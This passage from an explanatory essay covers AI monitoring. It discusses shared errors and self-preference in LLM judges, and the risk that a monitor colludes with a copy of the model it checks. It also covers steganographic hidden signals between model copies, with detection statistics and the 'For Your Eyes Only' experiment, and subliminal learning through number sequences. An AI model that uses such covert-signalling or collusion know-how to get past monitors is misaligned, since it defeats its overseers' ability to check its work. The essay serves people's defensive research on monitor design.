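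All of these results compare different models. Copies of one model should overlap even more. A second run can reveal an error only if the answer changes, and if a model gives a particular wrong answer in 95% of runs, two copies will both give it about 90% of the time. Asking the same model again therefore catches some random slips but almost none of the errors it makes consistently.

Similarity is harder to establish for open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to the request "Write a metaphor about time". It reported that the answers fell into two main groups, the larger comparing time to a river and the smaller to a weaver. Across many such requests, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight different models on average.

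*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes the two groups. It analysed both new and original answers and found one dominant image and many rarer ones. It also criticises the similarity score, because between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas passed the threshold for being alike. The critique doesn't settle whether the effect is real. Either way, the multiple-choice results are more relevant to a monitor, since two models that both compare time to a river haven't made a mistake.

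### Preference for one's own output

Goel and colleagues also tested whether models are more generous when judging models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked free-text answers from other models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5 7B got 41%.

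The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves (average correlation 0.84). Part of this correlation is legitimate, because models similar to a good judge tend to be good themselves. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. Replacing a copy with a different but similar model may therefore leave much of the bias in place.

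Newer models show the bias too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge favoured its own answers, placing them 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. Knowing which model had written an answer did not explain the effect.

Some apparent self-preference may instead reflect the judge's limited ability. A judge that can't solve a problem may approve its own wrong answer because it can't detect the mistake, and it might equally approve a wrong answer from another model of similar ability. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by comparing how judges treated their own answers with how they treated answers from equally capable models. On a set of mathematics problems, the correction removed nearly 99% of the measured self-preference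 on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, seven of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

The direction of the bias also varies. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three showed no measurable bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down the most. Yet Anthropic, which told models that they were grading their own work, found modest self-preference in Sonnet 4.5 and effectively none in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A developer can't safely rely on a published score for a model's bias, because the result depends on how researchers measured it.

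Shared errors and self-preference both show up in ordinary work where a model has nothing to gain, so researchers can measure them with tasks whose correct answers are known. A colluding monitor, by contrast, would catch a mistake in an ordinary test but let a similar one through when doing so served a goal it shared with the model it was checking. A monitor's score on ordinary tests therefore doesn't show whether it would collude.

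### Choosing and testing a monitor

Ordinary software should make any choice in a checking system that needs to be unpredictable, such as which pieces of work a person reviews or the order in which a judge sees competing answers. A model asked to choose what to inspect would probably leave gaps like those of the patrol agent, and a copy doing the work might avoid inspection without trying to, because it shares the same habits. Using software to choose removes this weakness, but a monitor can still read the right transcript and misjudge it.

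Developers should also measure agreement on the checking task itself, because how often two copies both say 42 is weak evidence of how often they overlook the same bug. A useful test would give each copy the instructions, material and reasoning settings it has in actual use. It would include errors people have already identified, some made by the monitor's own model and some by other models. If the monitor missed 30% of its own model's errors and 10% of equally difficult errors from other models, the gap would show how much independence the developer loses by using the same model. The two sets of errors must be equally difficult, because otherwise the gap might only mean that the model's own errors are harder to spot.

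The same test can show whether a second monitor is worth adding. A model from another family is a natural candidate, since being from the same family seems to affect how one model judges another. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and found signs of favouritism in nine of the 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models. An older or weaker model may share fewer blind spots with the worker, but it will probably miss more errors for other reasons. A second monitor is worth adding if it catches enough of the errors that the first one misses to justify the cost and the extra false alarms.

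## What this means for hidden signals in text

Even if a monitor cannot communicate with the model it checks, it still reads that model's work, which could contain a hidden message. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. It differs from encryption, which makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide that it exists. The theory of steganography is older than language models, and much of it concerns what an observer can detect.

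### The prisoners and the warden

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who want to plan an escape. The warden passes on their letters only if he can read them in full and they seem innocent, so the prisoners have to hide their plan in ordinary-looking letters.

The problem of hidden signals came from work on verifying a ban on nuclear tests. The host country had to be able to read everything the monitoring equipment sent from its soil. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) considers a system in which every message has two valid encrypted forms. The host can decrypt either form and find the message it expected, but a receiver who can tell the forms apart learns one extra bit from which one the sender chose. Any choice between two equally good wordings could carry a bit in the same way.

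Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, first presented in 1998, turned the warden's task into a statistical test. Let P_C be the distribution of ordinary messages and P_S the distribution of messages with something hidden in them. The observer sees a message and has to decide which distribution it came from. The difficulty depends on the relative entropy between the two:

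D = Σ P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x) / P_S(x))

If D is 0, the distributions are identical and the observer can only guess. In general, an observer who never makes a false accusation will miss a fraction of at least 2^−D of the hidden messages, which is half of them when D is 1 bit.

Security in this sense depends on what counts as ordinary communication. If the prisoners normally exchange strings of random digits, those strings can hide an encrypted message perfectly, but Cachin points out that no warden would allow such an exchange.

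### What a secret key adds

Cachin assumes that the observer knows everything about the method except a secret key that the sender and receiver share. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, also let the observer draw any number of ordinary messages from the source that the sender uses.

Suppose the prisoners' rule is that "begin" means yes and "start" means no. A warden who knows the rule can read the answer. If the prisoners instead toss a coin in private to decide which word means yes, the result is their key, and a warden who knows everything else learns nothing about the answer from seeing one of the words.

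Two isolated copies of a model have no secret key, because they have had no chance to agree on one in private. As when they try to match choices, they share only the model, so an overseer who can run it with the receiver's text and prompt can decode whatever the receiver can. The exception would be a document that both copies had read and the overseer had not, which they could use as a key.

Two parties can sometimes exchange hidden messages without sharing a secret in advance. *Public Key Steganography* gives methods for establishing a secret through ordinary-looking messages, even when an adversary reads all of them. These methods require the receiver to send something first, so they don't work when one copy of a model only reads another copy's work.

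### How much a choice can carry

A choice among four equally likely wordings can carry two bits, because two yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of them. Uneven odds reduce this amount. If a model normally uses one wording 70% of the time and three others 10% each, the choice can carry at most about 1.36 bits, the entropy of that distribution. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes a method that gets close to this limit over long texts without changing the distribution, and shows that no such method can exceed it.

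A model that favours certain answers can therefore hide less information in its choices. A number from 1 to 100 can carry up to 6.64 bits if every number is equally likely, but at most about 2.2 bits when GPT-4o chooses it, and none when Claude Sonnet 4.5 does, because it gave the same answer every time.

The same is true of ordinary prose. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures a model's freedom by its branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. A branching factor of 4 allows 2 bits per token, and one of 1.2 allows about 0.26. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which builds on that work, post-training sharply concentrates the probabilities early in a response, and written reasoning extends the effect to later parts.

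Developers can use the same mathematics openly to watermark text, so that someone with a secret key can check whether a particular model wrote it. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that a watermark also needs some entropy to be both undetectable without the key and hard to remove.

### What an observer can detect

A sender can exceed the entropy limit by changing how often it uses each option, but the change leaves evidence. Suppose a model normally writes "begin" 70% of the time and "start" 30% of the time wherever either would do. A sender that keeps those frequencies can transmit at most 0.88 bits per choice. Using the two words equally often raises this to 1 bit. The gain of 0.12 bits equals the relative entropy of the normal distribution with respect to the equal one, so here the extra capacity makes the sender easier to detect.

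An observer who knows the usual frequencies can count the words and flag the model when "begin" is too rare. With the thresholds in the table, a model that sends no hidden signal is flagged less than 5% of the time.

| Choices observed | Alarm if "begin" appears at most | Chance of missing the sender |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 times | 62% |
| 20 | 10 times | 41% |
| 50 | 29 times | 10% |
| 100 | 61 times | 1% |
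| 200 | 128 times | under 0.01% |

Ten choices give the observer very little evidence, but a hundred are nearly conclusive. Smaller shifts take far more choices to detect, because the evidence from each choice grows with the square of the shift. If the sender used "begin" 69% of the time instead of 50%, the shift from the usual rate would be much smaller, and the observer would need more than 30,000 choices to reduce the chance of missing it to 1%.

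This is the idea behind the square root law of steganography. To stay equally hard to detect in a longer text, a sender has to make the shift per choice smaller. In an example from *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021), a cover four times as large can hide only twice as many bits at the same risk of detection. The law is not universal, according to *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013), because in some models the hidden message can grow in proportion to the cover.

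One reason for the difference is how much the sender knows. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, explains that perfect security is possible only for a sender who knows the distribution of ordinary messages, and nobody knows it exactly for photographs. Software that can read a language model's token probabilities has access to this distribution for the model's text. But a model that chose its own words to carry a message, without such software, would have to predict its usual word frequencies and reproduce them. The experiments on self-prediction and random sampling suggest it would do both badly.

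The observer also has a harder task in a real document, where the usual frequency of "begin" depends on the context and the observer doesn't know which words to watch. Testing a thousand word pairs at a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 50 alarms from text with no hidden signal. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) argues that the classical tests don't apply to a model's reasoning text because no reference distribution is available, and that they can never catch a sender who keeps the frequencies unchanged. It proposes looking instead at how a text affects its recipient's behaviour.

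Auditors already use similar statistics to check whether a company is serving the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares samples from the company's service with samples from a reference copy of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) estimates the service's temperature, then calculates how likely its answers are under the claimed model. Estimating the temperature matters because a different temperature changes word frequencies even when there is no hidden message. Either test can show that the service's outputs differ from those expected of the advertised model, but not that they contain a hidden message.

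### A test with two isolated copies

*For Your Eyes Only* tested whether one copy of a model could pass information to another through text alone. The sending copy received two words, one marked as the target, and wrote a description of each. The receiving copy saw only the words and descriptions and had to name the target. Both copies knew the rules, but the researchers gave them no code for signaling the target.

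The 300 word pairs included 100 near-synonyms, such as "creator" and "maker", 100 pairs of abstract words and 100 pairs of concrete ones, such as "vessel" and "hotel". Each pair appeared twice, with a different word as the target each time, and the copies scored only if the receiver was right both times. A receiver that always named the first word would be right once and wrong once, so it would score nothing. A receiver that guessed at random would score on 25% of the pairs.

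When senders could signal openly, five of the seven models scored above 94%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every pair right. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 80% and the smaller of two Qwen models 69%. Senders were allowed to write "this is the target", and often did, so the two low scores are more surprising than the high ones. When senders had to hide the signal from an outside reader, most models did much worse, though one still succeeded on nearly every pair.

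Models communicated less successfully with models from other families than with copies of themselves, scoring 40% to 83% rather than 100%. The gap is probably exaggerated. The researchers measured it only with hidden signals, on 30 pairs they chose because all three models had already succeeded on them with their own copies. This choice guaranteed the 100% score but gave the cross-family combinations no such advantage.

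The receiver had no key, so an overseer running the same model with the receiver's prompt should have been able to identify the target about as well. As in the coordination games, both copies were following instructions, so the scores don't show that they would signal without being told to.

### Traits that pass through number sequences

Text can also carry traces of the model that wrote it when no one has tried to send anything. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preference by training on its number sequences, an effect they called subliminal learning. The basic experiment has four steps:

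1. An instruction tells a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of random numbers, and a filter removes any answer that contains anything else.
3. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on these numbers. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

A control student gets the same training on numbers from a model that wasn't instructed to prefer owls. Without this control, researchers couldn't tell whether the student's preference for owls came from the teacher's preference or from training on numbers in general.

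van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5 7B and extended it to other preferences. In the most dramatic case, the student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. But the effect was almost absent in Ministral 8B, and Qwen students trained on the numbers of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals.

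#### Where the preference is

Looking at the numbers reveals very little about the preference of the teacher model that generated them. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's sequences from control sequences. Given one random sequence of each kind, it ranked the two correctly about 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They concluded that no specific number carries the preference.

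That conclusion may be too strong, because a difference too small to see in one sequence can add up over 10,000 of them, just as a small shift in word choice does. To test the role of frequencies, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small research models called Pythia. In OLMo models it kept 5% to 36%, so most of the preference there must depend on something else, such as the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

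Other work suggests that a few tokens are especially influential. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the effect weakened when training excluded the positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. In its own data from an owl-loving teacher, five tokens per sequence accounted for about two thirds of the difference in probability between owl-loving and neutral prompts.

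#### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the starting weights shared by teacher and student. The same weights produce both a model's numbers and its answers about animals. If a student starts from the teacher's original weights, training it to imitate the teacher's numbers also tends to make it more like the teacher in other ways. Training a model with different starting weights on the same numbers need not have this effect.

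Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student had in common. The table shows the share of students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did, and the median increase in the animal's probability among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
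| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect is far stronger when the teacher and student share a starting model, but it can occur when they don't. When students learned from the teacher's full token probabilities instead of its numbers, those that shared the teacher's starting model had no consistent advantage, perhaps because the probabilities include those of the animal names.

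Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standard instruction as in training, but in only 13% without it. Tang and colleagues, however, found the effect after training all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation, although that model had only 160 million parameters.

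#### Neither a message nor an agreement

The teacher in these experiments is told to love owls and asked for numbers, but it isn't told that a student exists. The student acquires the preference because training changes its weights, not by decoding a message. A monitor that reads another copy's work isn't being trained on it, so subliminal learning gives the two copies no way to communicate during a check.

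The signal that reaches the student is also too crude to carry much of a message. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers set up to love, hate or merely think about owls. All three kinds of teacher shifted the students' representations of images towards owls by a similar amount. The students' text answers did differ somewhat. Students of the owl-loving teacher named the owl as their favourite animal in 9% of answers, while students of the owl-hating teacher never did. But even the owl-hating teacher's students gave the owl a higher probability than the original model did.

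Van der Weijden and colleagues found that single digits transmitted preferences better than three-digit numbers. They had expected the opposite, because a random three-digit number can carry about three times as many bits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student strengthened subliminal learning, by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. Hadley and Gultepe take this as a sign that the effect depends on the structure of the weights and not on meaning in the data.

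Developers who train a new model on text written by an older one risk passing on a trait even if they remove every mention of it. Comparing the new model with a control student can reveal the problem after training. Developers may also be able to screen the data beforehand. Hadley and Gultepe gave teacher models a trait by adding a known pattern to their internal activity. They found that the changes the teachers' data would make to a model in training correlated with that pattern.
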